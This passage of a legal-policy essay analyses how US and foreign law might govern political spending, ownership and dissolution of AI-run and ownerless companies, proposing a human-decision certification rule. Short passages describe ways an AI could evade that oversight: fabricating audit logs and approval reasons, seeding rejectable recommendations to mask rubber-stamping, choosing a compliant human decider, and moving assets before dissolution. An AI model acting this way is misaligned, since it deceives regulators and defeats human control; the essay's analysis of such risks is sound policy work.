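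Another reason to protect companies' political speech is that voters have an interest in hearing arguments, whoever makes them. If the battery bill would double the price of bicycle lights, that fact is equally useful to voters whether a human, Marta's company or an ownerless company pays to publicise it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

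This is the best argument for protecting an ownerless company's adverts. It also supports disclosure, because voters can judge an advert better if they know who paid for it. It is a weaker argument for protecting a secret $1 million gift to a non-profit, because voters learn nothing from the gift until someone else spends it.

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a chatbot company, Character Technologies, rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. An AI-run company would probably have less trouble showing that its political adverts are speech, because courts are much more familiar with political adverts than with chatbot conversations.

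The third reason is distrust of the people who make the rules. Politicians who can decide which speakers to silence may choose their opponents. A ban on political spending by "AI-run companies" would create this risk, because almost every large company will use AI in some of its decisions, and officials could classify a company as AI-run shortly after it criticised them.

A ban that applied only to companies with no human owner or controller would leave officials less discretion. It would still treat speakers differently because of what they are, which the government usually can't do under *Citizens United*. But the Court was worried that the government would take the right to speak away from disfavoured people, and these companies might have no people behind them. Courts have also accepted at least one restriction based on the speaker, a ban on most foreign nationals spending on American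 elections.

Courts would therefore probably protect political spending by Marta's company almost as fully as any other company's. The ownerless company has a weaker claim, based mainly on the rights of its listeners. No American court is known to have decided a case about either kind of company.

### Removing the power to spend

Montana and Hawaii have tried to avoid *Citizens United* by changing company law. They argue that states create companies and decide what powers to give them, so a state can withhold the power to spend money on elections. In a document quoted by KTVU, the Center for American Progress, the think tank that developed the theory, argues that "without the power to do so, the right to do so has no meaning".

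Montana has tried to restrict corporate political spending for over a century. It banned companies from spending on elections in 1912, after years of domination by mine owners known as the Copper Kings. The Supreme Court applied *Citizens United* to strike down the ban in 2012 (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). That year, 75% of voters backed a new measure, but a state court overturned it (Ballotpedia, *Montana Secretary of State certifies three ballot initiatives for November*).

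On 3 November 2026, about 65% of Montana's voters approved Initiative 194, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The full text, in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, says that "artificial persons" have no power to spend money supporting or opposing candidates, parties, political committees or ballot questions. A company that does so forfeits the privileges that Montana law gives it, including limited liability. To get them back, it must give up all the money it spent and promise to comply.

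The initiative doesn't mention AI, but it would affect AI-run companies. It defines an artificial person as an entity that gets its existence, legal status or limited liability from Montana law. If Montana ever made an AI system a legal person, this definition would probably cover it.

The penalty would work much better against Marta than against an ownerless company. If she had formed her LLC in Montana and it spent money on an election, she could lose her limited liability, and the company's creditors might be able to pursue her savings. An ownerless company has nobody who needs limited liability, so the state would have to rely on court orders and on recovering the money. A company formed in Delaware would keep its Delaware limited liability, because the penalty removes only privileges that Montana grants.

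But Marta could avoid the ban more easily than an ownerless company could. The initiative exempts individuals, so her company could pay her a dividend and she could spend it on adverts herself. Its opponents complained that billionaires could do the same. An ownerless company has no one to pay a dividend to. It could hire someone to spend the money, but that person would be a front, and the state could treat the spending as the company's own.

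The exemption for political committees may cause more trouble. Akintola writes in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending* that companies would have to send their money through these committees, but the ban's text also bars companies from giving to them. Montana's election law already treats some organisations that spend money on elections as political committees, even if politics isn't their main purpose. A company might argue that spending the money makes it a committee and so exempts it from the ban. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the whole law, but the drafters could have prevented the argument.

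The initiative doesn't cover lobbying either. The AI could still spend the whole $1 million trying to persuade legislators after the election.

### The court cases so far

The Montana Republican Party and several non-profits filed a federal lawsuit against the Montana Plan ballot initiative on election night (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). They argue that the initiative violates their rights to speak and associate. They also say it is so vague and broad that it could punish routine work such as publishing scorecards of legislators' votes (Thomas, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*).

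In May, Hawaii passed a similar law that takes effect in July 2027. A local think tank and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce each challenged it in court, and both lawsuits were awaiting rulings in mid-November, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026). Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported that the state attorney general's office had opposed the bill, partly because it would be difficult and expensive to defend (*Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics*, 2026).

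Tom Moore, who developed the theory, says that no court has held that a state must give companies the power to spend money on politics. Critics such as the law firm Holtzman Vogel (*Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*) reply that a total ban on corporate election spending conflicts with both *Citizens United* and *Bellotti*, however the state describes it.

The critics have the stronger argument under current law. The Supreme Court has long held that a government usually can't make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it doesn't have to provide. The Court has also considered the idea that companies are the state's creations. Justice Byron White wrote in *Bellotti* that the state "need not permit its own creation to consume it", but he was in dissent. The initiative also covers Montana's federal elections, in which federal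 campaign law overrides state law on many points.

The theory might be stronger if the law applied only to companies that no human owns or controls. The plaintiffs' most sympathetic argument in Montana is that the initiative stops individuals from pooling their money to be heard, but in an ownerless company no individuals have pooled their money. Listeners would still have an interest in hearing the company's arguments, though a state could meet part of that interest by letting humans make the same arguments with their own money.

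Even if the courts uphold Montana's law, the Republican majority in the legislature can amend or repeal it, according to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*. The campaign behind the law had proposed a constitutional amendment, which legislators couldn't have repealed on their own, but it wasn't on the November ballot.

A narrower rule may be safer. Another part of Michigan's Proposal 2 bars regulated utilities and major state contractors from making political contributions. Two utilities have challenged it, but the judge hasn't blocked it. Federal law already bars federal contractors from contributing to federal candidates, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban for individual contractors in 2015. These rules depend on a company's relationship with the government, regardless of who runs it, so they would apply to an AI-run company that assessed taxes for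 a state. Such a company is the kind most likely to create the financial dependence that the East India companies did.

### Canada, India and Argentina

Other democracies limit company money more directly. Since 2007, only citizens and permanent residents have been allowed to give money to federal parties and candidates in Canada. Companies can still pay for their own election adverts, but they must register once they have spent C$500, and in the 2021 election each could spend only a little over C$500,000 during the campaign. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld spending limits like these in 2004 because they stop the wealthy from dominating the debate. The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Citizens United*.

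Canadian law forbids a company to split itself, or work with others, to get around the limit on political spending. Shareholders of the English East India Company used the same kind of splitting to get extra votes. If one AI ran ten companies, investigators would still have to show that the ten were acting together, and identical instructions to the AI would be good evidence of that.

In India, a company can give political parties up to 7.5% of its average net profits over the previous three years, and can't give anything until it is three years old. Its board must approve each gift, and directors of Indian companies must be human. The government abolished the 7.5% cap in 2017, but the Supreme Court restored it in 2024, partly because without it even loss-making companies could be used to give money to parties.

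This kind of cap is much harder to avoid by splitting a company into several. To give $1 million, an Indian company would need average profits of about $13.3 million. Ten companies that each earned a tenth of those profits could give no more in total than one company that earned all of them. However, the cap rises with profits, so it restricts a rich AI-run company much less than a fixed limit would.

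Argentina banned companies from donating to election campaigns in 2009, but a 2019 law allowed it again. The change followed a scandal in Buenos Aires province, where the official list of donors to a 2017 campaign included welfare recipients who said they had given nothing. Donations must now go through the banking system, and no donor, human or company, can give a party more than 2% of the party's campaign spending limit. Government contractors and gambling companies can't donate at all. Parties can't buy television or radio adverts, because the state allocates the airtime.

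Published accounts of Milei's company bill don't mention a separate rule for automated companies, so these companies could apparently donate like any other Argentine company. Because the 2% limit applies to each donor, ten automated companies run by one AI could provide up to 20% of a party's campaign budget, unless the electoral courts treated them as a single donor.

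## Foreign-influence law as a model for restricting AI-directed politics

The ban on foreign spending in American elections could be a model for limits on AI. Courts have upheld it even though it singles out certain speakers. Section 30121 of title 52 of the US Code bars foreign nationals from giving money to candidates or parties, and from spending it for or against a candidate, in any federal, state or local election. The definition of a foreign national, reproduced in FindLaw's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* (2024), covers individuals who are neither Americans nor permanent residents, as well as "foreign principals" such as foreign governments and companies formed abroad.

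The ban therefore already applies to some AI-run companies. An Argentine automated company couldn't spend money on an American election, whether a person or an AI ran it. But the definition doesn't mention AI, so the ban doesn't stop an AI from directing the political spending of Marta's American company.

### Who belongs to the political community

Two foreign citizens on temporary work visas challenged the ban in 2010. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer in New York, wanted to hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama's re-election. Asenath Steiman, a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to a Republican senator. A three-judge federal court ruled against them in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court.

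Kavanaugh started from Supreme Court cases that let governments exclude foreign citizens from voting, serving on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public school teachers. He took these cases to mean that foreign citizens have no constitutional right to take part in a political community's self-government. He reasoned that paying for campaign adverts is at least as close to self-government as working as a probation officer. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in January 2012 without hearing argument or writing an opinion, and the FEC still enforces the ban.

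But the court read the ban narrowly. Foreign nationals may still pay for ballot-initiative campaigns and for issue ads, which don't tell people how to vote. In *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections*, Campaign Legal Center objects that this lets foreign governments secretly spend millions as long as they word their ads carefully.

### Who decides at an American subsidiary

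A company formed and based in the United States isn't a foreign national, even if a foreign company owns all of it, so it can spend money on elections. But under an FEC rule (eCFR, *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*), no foreign national may control its decisions about that spending, or even "directly or indirectly participate" in them. In 2006 the FEC confirmed that an American corporation with a foreign board member could make political contributions if citizens or permanent residents made all the decisions about them.

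If a Canadian firm bought Marta's company, its American managers could still spend $1 million against the battery bill's sponsor, but the Canadian chief executive couldn't join the call where they chose the target.

Foreign-influence rules about who makes a company's political decisions are a better model for AI than rules about who owns the company, because an AI manager doesn't own anything. A person could hold every share in a company while an AI made all its political decisions, and a limit on AI ownership would not apply.

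### Why ownership thresholds failed

Several states and cities thought the federal rule was too weak and added limits based on how much of a company foreigners own.

| Law | Which companies it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | One foreign investor owns 1%, several own 5% between them, or one takes part in political decisions | A federal court blocked it permanently in February 2025 |
| Maine | A foreign government, or a company it mostly owns, holds 5% or takes part in political decisions | A federal court blocked it in early 2024, and the case was still open in January 2026 |
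| Alaska | Similar 5% threshold | No known constitutional challenge by July 2025 |

In *Minnesota Chamber of Commerce v. John Choi* (2025), the federal district court in Minnesota accepted that the state had a compelling interest in keeping foreigners from controlling companies' election spending. But the state couldn't name any company whose election spending had been influenced by a minority foreign investor. Its expert witness said she wouldn't expect to have any evidence because such influence would be secret, but this didn't persuade the judge. The court later awarded the Chamber of Commerce $706,856 in legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Commerce Group Gets Fees in Political Contribution Row*.

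Minnesota's thresholds also covered far too many companies. In a study of 111 large listed companies, 98% exceeded the 5% limit on foreign ownership. Yet a foreign board member who owned no shares could have directed a company's political spending without triggering the law, and an ownership threshold would miss an AI manager for the same reason.

Maine's law grew out of a dispute over a power line. Between 2013 and 2023, Central Maine Power and its affiliates spent nearly $73 million on the state's ballot campaigns, and a company owned by the province of Québec spent about $22 million. In November 2023, 86% of voters approved a ban on election spending by companies under foreign government influence. In *Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld an order blocking the ban.

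The ban covered Central Maine Power partly because Qatar's sovereign wealth fund indirectly owned between 7% and 11% of it. The court saw no sign that Qatar had tried to influence the company's spending. The company had a simpler motive to spend, since voters were considering whether to cancel its power line and seize its assets. The judges suspected that Maine was trying to silence one side of a local argument. Free Speech For People, which supports the law, replies that the spending gave voters a legitimate reason to worry about foreign money.

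Versant Power, Maine's other main utility, shows that ownership and control can be separate. The city of Calgary indirectly owns all of the company, but an agreement that Maine's utility regulator approved bars the city from taking part in management decisions.

The First Circuit thought Maine's second test, whether a foreign government took part in the decision, was a better fit because it focused on conduct, but still considered it too broad. A difference that matters particularly for AI is that the federal rule keeps the foreigner out of the decision and lets the company speak, whereas Maine's law barred the whole company from speaking.

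The Maine Ethics Commission has told its members that it can't enforce the law for now. Versant Power (2025) asked the district court for a final judgment against it in November 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *Amicus Brief in Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission* (2026) asked the court to save at least the ban on spending by foreign governments themselves and the related disclosure rules.

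### Registration instead of a ban

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) is less restrictive. Anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other "foreign principal" must generally register with the Justice Department. Registered agents must report their activities and payments and label the material they distribute, but the law does not limit what they can say.

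Courts have upheld this requirement several times. In 1951, one court wrote that the Act "merely requires persons carrying on certain activities to identify themselves", a passage Judge Seth Aframe quoted in his separate opinion in the Maine case.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) could be adapted to AI quite easily because the duty to register falls on the agent, whom American courts can reach even when they can't reach the principal. A lobbyist who took instructions from an AI could register in the same way, and nobody would have to decide whether the AI was a legal person. FARA also covers lobbying and issue advocacy, which the ban on foreign election spending does not.

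### A rule for AI

Lawmakers couldn't adapt the FEC rule just by replacing "foreign national" with "AI system". The rule's prohibition applies to the foreign national, but an AI that isn't a legal person can't have legal duties, so a new rule would have to bind the company and the people in it. The FEC rule also bans any participation, however indirect. Applied to AI, that would stop a company from asking a chatbot which senators had voted for a bill. A new rule would have to let AI systems advise on political decisions but not make them.

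A workable version might apply to every organisation that spends more than, say, $10,000 a year on elections:

1. A named human, who must be a citizen or permanent resident, decides whether to spend, how much, and for or against whom. An AI may research the options, recommend one, write the adverts and make the payment.
2. She must be free to refuse. No contract or company rule may bind her to follow the AI, and the company may not dismiss her for disagreeing with it.
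3. Within seven business days, she certifies under penalty of perjury that she made these decisions, and explains her reasons in a few sentences.
4. For five years, the company keeps the AI's recommendation, the model's version and instructions, and a record of what she read and when she approved the spending. The certificate is public, but investigators need a specific reason to see the rest.
5. A person or company that lobbies or runs issue ads on an AI's instructions, when no human has chosen the position, registers and says so.

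The first four parts adapt the FEC rule, and the fifth adapts FARA. The deadline and the perjury clause come from Minnesota's law, which made chief executives certify that their companies were not under foreign influence. Washington State requires a narrower certificate, which states that no foreign national helped decide on a contribution. The first four parts would apply whether or not an organisation used AI, so officials wouldn't need the power to decide which companies were "AI-run", a power they could abuse.

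Parts of the rule resemble California's requirement for a responsible officer and Kulveit and colleagues' proposal for human oversight of critical decisions, though neither deals specifically with AI-directed political spending.

### Ten seconds

Suppose the AI recommends giving $200,000 to a super PAC that opposes the battery bill's sponsor. Marta gets a notification and taps "approve" ten seconds later.

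Existing federal law allows this, as long as no foreign national was involved. A rule that required only human approval would allow it too. Under the stricter rule, whether it is allowed depends on what happened before the notification arrived.

If Marta had told the AI a week earlier to find a way to spend $200,000 against the sponsor, she had already chosen the target and the amount, and ten seconds was long enough to check that the AI had done what she asked. If she had told it only to maximise profits, she had made no political decision before the notification arrived, and she could hardly have made one in ten seconds. She would commit perjury if she knowingly certified that she had.

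A minimum reading time wouldn't help much, because she could leave the screen open while she made lunch. The record of her decisions over several years would be more revealing. Suppose a person who thought about each recommendation would reject 5% of them. The chance that she would approve $n$ in a row is

$$0.95^n.$$

For 200 recommendations, the chance of a perfect record is less than one in 25,000, so one would be very suspicious. For ten, the chance is about 60%, so a perfect record would mean almost nothing. Most companies make few political donations, so this test would work mainly on the largest spenders. Even then, an honest AI could have a perfect record because it had learned Marta's opinions and proposed only what she would have chosen. A dishonest one could avoid a perfect record by adding a few bad ideas for her to reject.

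An ownerless company would have to hire a person to decide on its election spending. The rule would stop the AI from firing that person for refusing, but the AI could still choose someone who already agreed with it. Foreign parent companies have a similar indirect power because they elect the directors of their American subsidiaries. To prevent an AI from using this power, a legislature would probably have to bar ownerless companies from election spending altogether.

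### Is an AI an outsider?

The best case for treating an AI as an outsider comes from Kavanaugh's explanation of why Congress could exempt permanent residents from the ban. They have a long-term stake in American society and share some of citizens' obligations, such as eligibility for military service. An AI system has no comparable stake and can't serve in the military. Kavanaugh also quoted Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote that the Founders feared foreign powers because foreigners had "no basic investment in the well-being of the country", which is at least as true of an AI as of a Canadian lawyer who lives in New York.

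The reply is that the ban protects the country from other nations, and a model that a Californian firm trained and Marta rents has no ties to a rival state. Kavanaugh wrote that the ban was meant to limit participation by non-Americans, not by everyone who can't vote. Children can't vote either, but he counted them as members of the political community, along with American companies. He also relied on the government's unusually broad powers over foreign citizens, and no similar body of law gives it such powers over software.

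*Bluman* may also be less secure than it looks. *Contextualizing Corruption*, a law review article, argues that the "political community" cases behind it are relics of a more xenophobic time, and that the decision conflicts with *Citizens United*. The charge of xenophobia wouldn't apply to a rule about software, but an AI rule that relied on *Bluman* would be vulnerable to challenge if the Supreme Court narrowed the decision.

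The analogy with foreigners is strongest for an AI person, which would speak for itself and have no human members. It is nearly as strong for an ownerless company, because Kavanaugh defended American companies' rights partly on the grounds that citizens make them up. Marta's company does consist of a citizen, so the analogy supports keeping the AI out of the final decision but gives no reason to keep her company out of the debate.

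Existing law might already cover some cases in which an AI conveys a foreign government's or company's instructions. If a foreign developer secretly trained its model to favour certain candidates, and an American company followed the model's advice, the developer might be participating indirectly in the company's decision. Only selling a general-purpose model would probably not count as participation.

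### The burden on people who use AI to speak

Judge Aframe's opinion contains the most serious objection to an AI rule. He argued that outside sources influence everything speakers say, and that the government can't silence an American company because it disapproves of one of those sources. As long as the foreign government doesn't control the company, the company itself decides what to say. On this view, Marta has as much right to follow an AI's advice as a newspaper editorial's, even if she follows it without much thought.

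The proposed rule respects this better than a ban would, because the person deciding could still take the AI's advice every time. But it would also regulate how a company makes decisions, and courts dislike that. In 2012 the First Circuit applied its toughest test to a Puerto Rican law that set detailed requirements companies and unions had to meet before spending money on politics. The court objected that the law reached "deep into the mechanics of an organization's own self-governance". Maine's law didn't have this problem, but the proposed rule would, because it governs who decides and whether that person is free to refuse.

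Supporters could answer that the rule doesn't stop anyone from saying anything. Marta could spend the same $200,000 on the same day if she made the decision herself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota mentioned the FEC's rule and Washington's certificate as less restrictive ways to keep out foreign influence, which is encouraging for an AI version, although it didn't have to decide whether either was constitutional.

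The lack of evidence is a bigger problem. Minnesota lost partly because it could show only that foreign shareholders *might* influence a company, and a legislature that restricted AI today would have much the same difficulty. It could begin by requiring certificates and records, which courts accept more readily than limits on spending. If the records later showed that AI systems were choosing candidates while their owners approved everything, the legislature would have evidence for stricter rules. By then, however, some AI-run companies might be rich enough to oppose those rules.

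Individuals who speak for themselves should be exempt. A voter with poor English who uses a chatbot to write a letter to a newspaper is the kind of person that free speech protects. The $10,000 threshold would also exempt a tenants' group that asks an AI to design its leaflets.

### Catching a breach

Bradley Smith, a former FEC commissioner and the Chamber's expert in the Minnesota case, said that about 80% of the agency's investigations begin with a complaint, which means somebody has to notice a possible violation. Foreign money often leaves clues, and federal regulations list several that should make a campaign suspicious, such as a foreign address or a transfer from a foreign bank. But a donation that an AI chose looks exactly like one that a person chose.

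An AI-run company might also have no employees to report that Marta never read the recommendations. Its log would then be the main evidence, and the AI could have written both the log and Marta's reasons for approving the donation. Investigators could compare the log and the reasons with the model supplier's records, which would be harder for the company to alter.

Fines alone would probably not be enough. For a knowing and wilful breach of the foreign-national ban, the FEC describes a civil penalty of up to twice the amount involved, or $10,000 if that is more. Marta's company could therefore pay at most $400,000 for a $200,000 donation. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be $20,000, far less than the company would lose if the bill would cost it millions.

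Violating the ban can also bring up to five years in prison, and a similar penalty would give Marta a reason to read what she signs. Kavanaugh cautioned that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the law. Explaining the rule above the signature on the certificate would help them prove this, because a signer would find it hard to claim ignorance.

Recipients of donations could do some of the checking. The foreign-money rules already penalise a campaign that ignores obvious warning signs, and protect one that asks a suspicious donor for a copy of a US passport. The law could similarly require a super PAC to obtain the certificate and speak to the person who signed it before accepting a large donation. A treasurer who wants the money has little reason to ask hard questions, but even a short call could reveal that the donor didn't know which candidate her money was meant to defeat.

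## Personhood bans, ownership limits and company relocation

Election-spending rules still allow an AI-run company to exist and grow. Some American legislators would rather limit what an AI system can be, own or manage. Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio state representative, wants to deny AI even limited legal status, such as the power to own property or serve as a company manager, according to *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026). Claggett told NPR that a human must always be responsible before the court. He hopes enough states will pass similar bills to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide.

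### Four laws that leave AI-run companies alone

Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood, and four states have enacted bans, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

| State | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | A general definition of "person" |
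| Utah | Law since 2024 | Government bodies may not "grant" or "recognize" legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, algorithms, software or machines |
| Ohio (HB 469) | In a House committee in April 2026 | No AI persons, no AI ownership of property, and no AI as "officer, director, manager, or similar role" |

AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that North Dakota's is a definition that only helps courts interpret other statutes. North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations. Tennessee's law is also a definition, according to the summary on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

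Idaho's first draft had a similar problem. It covered "animals", which include humans, and "inanimate objects", which arguably include companies. Within a week the sponsor had changed "animals" to "nonhuman animals" and added a clause protecting the companies and other business entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The most natural reading is that the clause protects types of entity rather than individual companies, so an LLC formed last week is still a legal person. Delaware's AIC would be a new type, so if Idaho ever copied it, opponents could argue that it amounted to AI personhood.

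Utah's wording is the most careful. It defines personhood to include the rights and duties of companies, and it binds courts as well as agencies. If another country made an AI system a legal person, a Utah court could not let that AI sue in its own name. Idaho bans only "granting" personhood, which might not stop an Idaho court from recognizing a status that another country had granted. But even in Utah, the AI could avoid the ban by having a company sue for it.

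An animal-rights group challenged Utah's law in January 2025. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional, but *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) described the case as pending a year later.

AI Frontiers expects these laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems already lack legal rights. Their main purpose is to stop judges from developing AI personhood case by case. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws expires, and suggests a ten-year limit so that legislators would have to reconsider them. A limit would do no harm, but even without one, a later legislature could repeal these laws much more easily than it could withdraw personhood.

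None of the four laws would affect Marta's bicycle-light shop, because the AI that runs it isn't a legal person. Tennessee's sponsors cited AI chief executives and AI candidates as reasons for their bill (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). But a human chief executive who does whatever an AI recommends is still a "person". The definition could stop an AI from formally becoming an LLC's manager where the law requires a manager to be a person, but Marta could still use an operating agreement like Bayern's.

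### What Ohio's bill would do to Marta's shop

A separate section of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* voids any appointment of an AI as a company officer, director or manager. It would void Marta's appointment of the AI as her LLC's manager, but it might not apply if she named herself manager and followed the AI's advice. An opponent could argue that an AI which makes every decision serves in a "similar role" whatever its title. But the bill defines AI so broadly that this reading might also cover ordinary pricing software. And since the only penalty is that the appointment is void, the section would have no effect on a company that had made no appointment.

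The section on property only denies AI systems legal recognition as owners or controllers of property. It doesn't stop an AI from running a company's bank account, so Marta could still let one make the payments. The bill attributes assets that an AI manages to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. For the shop, that is presumably the company, although the developer might claim a share.

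The sections on liability would affect Marta more. An owner must properly supervise any AI that could affect people's safety or property, and failing to do so may count as negligence. The bill defines an "owner" as anyone who exercises authority over the AI, so Marta is probably one, alongside her company. If she approved the untested batteries in ten seconds, this duty would strengthen her customers' case against her. Another section protects investors from veil-piercing, with exceptions such as deliberately leaving the company with too little money.

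Claggett wants a human to answer for every AI, but his bill doesn't guarantee this because it defines owners to include corporations and other legal entities. If an AI ran a company that had no owners, the company itself would be the AI's owner, and victims would find no human behind the company.

Ohio's HB 469 lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of December 2026. Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that TechNet, a trade group that includes several leading AI firms, opposes the bill. AI Frontiers reports that bills in Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

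### Owners that never die

Medieval English kings faced the problem of an owner that never dies. A lord collected a payment when a tenant's land passed to an heir, controlled the land while the heir was a child, and took it back if there was no heir. When a tenant gave land to a monastery, which never died, the lord lost all of this income. Lawyers called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand". In 1279, Edward I's Statute of Mortmain forbade religious houses to acquire more land and let lords seize any they did acquire.

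Donors soon found ways around the statute. A monastery would sue a donor, claiming that it already owned his land, and he would deliberately lose. Parliament responded in 1285 by having juries check such claims. Donors also gave land to friends who held it for the monastery's benefit, much as a front man holds a company today, until a statute of 1391 banned the practice. The Crown itself sold licences to acquire land despite the statute.

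Henry VIII was able to dissolve the monasteries and take their land because they couldn't move it abroad. A company whose main assets are money and software would leave much less behind if it moved to another country.

### Why American states stopped capping companies

In the nineteenth century, American states limited how large companies could grow. An 1811 New York law let manufacturers of certain goods form companies with at most $100,000 in capital, for at most 20 years. Massachusetts capped manufacturing companies at $1 million until 1899. Legislators feared that large companies would become monopolies and gain political power. Limits on a company's purposes also stopped it from moving its profits into unrelated businesses.

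Railways, oil refineries and steelworks needed far more capital than the early caps allowed, so states would have had to raise the caps even if no companies had relocated. But relocation helps explain why states abandoned caps altogether. From the late 1880s, New Jersey let its companies own shares in other companies, which made it easy to combine competitors under one owner.

The sugar industry used this almost at once. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company, partly because the company had surrendered control of its business to the board of a trust that also ran its competitors. (A court might one day rule the same way on a company that surrenders control to an AI.) Within a year the trust reorganised as a New Jersey corporation and carried on refining sugar.

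New Jersey tightened its company laws in 1913 under Governor Woodrow Wilson. Companies moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier rules, and most of the business never returned, even after New Jersey repealed the reforms. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis called the competition between states a race "not of diligence but of laxity". He wrote that the leading industrial states had abandoned limits on companies because a company could always incorporate elsewhere, not because they had decided the limits were undesirable.

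Federal law was harder to escape. Standard Oil had moved to New Jersey, but the Supreme Court still upheld its break-up in 1911 under the Sherman Act, a federal law against monopolies.

### Modern versions of the old limits

If every company must have a human owner, the state can take a share when that owner dies, as a medieval lord could when a tenant died. In 2026, U.S. federal estate tax takes 40% of an estate's value above $15 million. No estate tax is ever due on an ownerless company, but if an owner died and left her children a business worth $100 million, her estate would owe about $34 million.

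A permanent trust could weaken a rule requiring a human owner by holding the company's shares. South Dakota in 1983 and Delaware in 1995 abolished old limits on how long many trusts could last, and both attracted trust business from other states. The rule would therefore have to require a living person who can take out the money and replace the AI.

**Asset caps.** In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It lifted the cap in 2025, when it was satisfied with the bank's reforms. The cap worked because Wells Fargo was a single company that couldn't operate without its regulators' approval, which a company selling bicycle lights doesn't need. If the law capped each AI-run company at $10 million, an AI managing $500 million could divide it among 50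 LLCs. The cap would have to apply to the combined assets of all the companies that one AI runs for the same owner, but no American register records which companies those are.

**Compulsory distribution.** US tax law already makes some organisations pay out money. Private charitable foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. Property companies called real estate investment trusts must distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to keep their tax advantages. The effect on a shop that starts with $150,000 and earns 20% a year would be large:

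| Rule | Assets after 20 years |
|---|---|
| No compulsory distribution | $5.75 million |
| 5% of assets each year | about $2.5 million |
| 90% of profits each year | about $223,000 |

Marta could put her dividends into another AI-run company, but she would have to choose to do so each year, after paying tax on them. A company without owners would need someone else to receive the money, such as a public fund. Companies could avoid a rule based on profits by spending everything on expansion, so a rule based on assets would be harder to evade.

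Since 1969, American tax law has also penalised private foundations that own too much of a business. Together, a foundation and its insiders can usually hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Denmark allows much more, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no owners, controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Humans run the foundation, but it shows that an ownerless entity can hold great wealth for decades and that one country's ownership limit doesn't bind another.

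### What dissolution leaves running

A state's power to dissolve companies is harder to use as an off-switch for AI-run corporations than Alexander and Simon suggest. State officials usually have to prove fraud or serious abuse in court, unless the company has failed to pay its taxes or file its reports.

In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, alleging that its leaders had misused its money. The association filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there, but a bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing because the association had not filed it in good faith. In 2022 a New York judge refused to allow dissolution, since other remedies could deal with the alleged misconduct. A powerful AI-run company that had broken no law would be even harder to dissolve.

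Even a successful dissolution would leave the AI running. Once the company had paid its creditors, Marta could use whatever was left to start another company with the same AI, and any company the AI already ran in another state would keep operating.

Dissolution would do more damage to an ownerless company because no owner would receive what is left. In Britain a dissolved company's remaining property goes to the Crown, and an American state would probably take it as unclaimed property. The AI would have a strong reason to move the money first, so a court would need to freeze the company's accounts before announcing anything.

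A court could also order the firm that hosts the AI to suspend it. Alexander and Simon compare a reversible suspension to quarantine or detention before trial, which restricts someone's liberty without destroying them. If the AI isn't a legal person, the court would have to weigh only the rights of the company and its customers. The order would stop only the copies on that firm's computers, so a copy of a freely downloadable model could keep running on a server in another country.

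### A Delaware company in Ohio

Only the state that created a company can dissolve it. If Marta formed a Delaware AIC through an LLC and sold lights to bicycle shops in Ohio, Ohio could withdraw the AIC's permission to do business there, but the company would still exist.

Ohio would also have difficulty changing who managed the company. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs who can be a director, how owners vote and what duties managers owe. Without this rule, a company trading in 50 states might need to satisfy 50 different sets of rules about who sat on its board.

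HB 469 bars AI managers in "any" corporation or other legal entity, so Ohio could argue that it covers Delaware companies too. An Ohio court would have to follow a clear instruction from its own legislature unless it was unconstitutional. A Delaware court would probably apply Delaware law. In 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply a California law that extended the state's shareholder voting rules to some companies from other states. Whether HB 469 covers a Delaware company might therefore depend on which court heard the case first.

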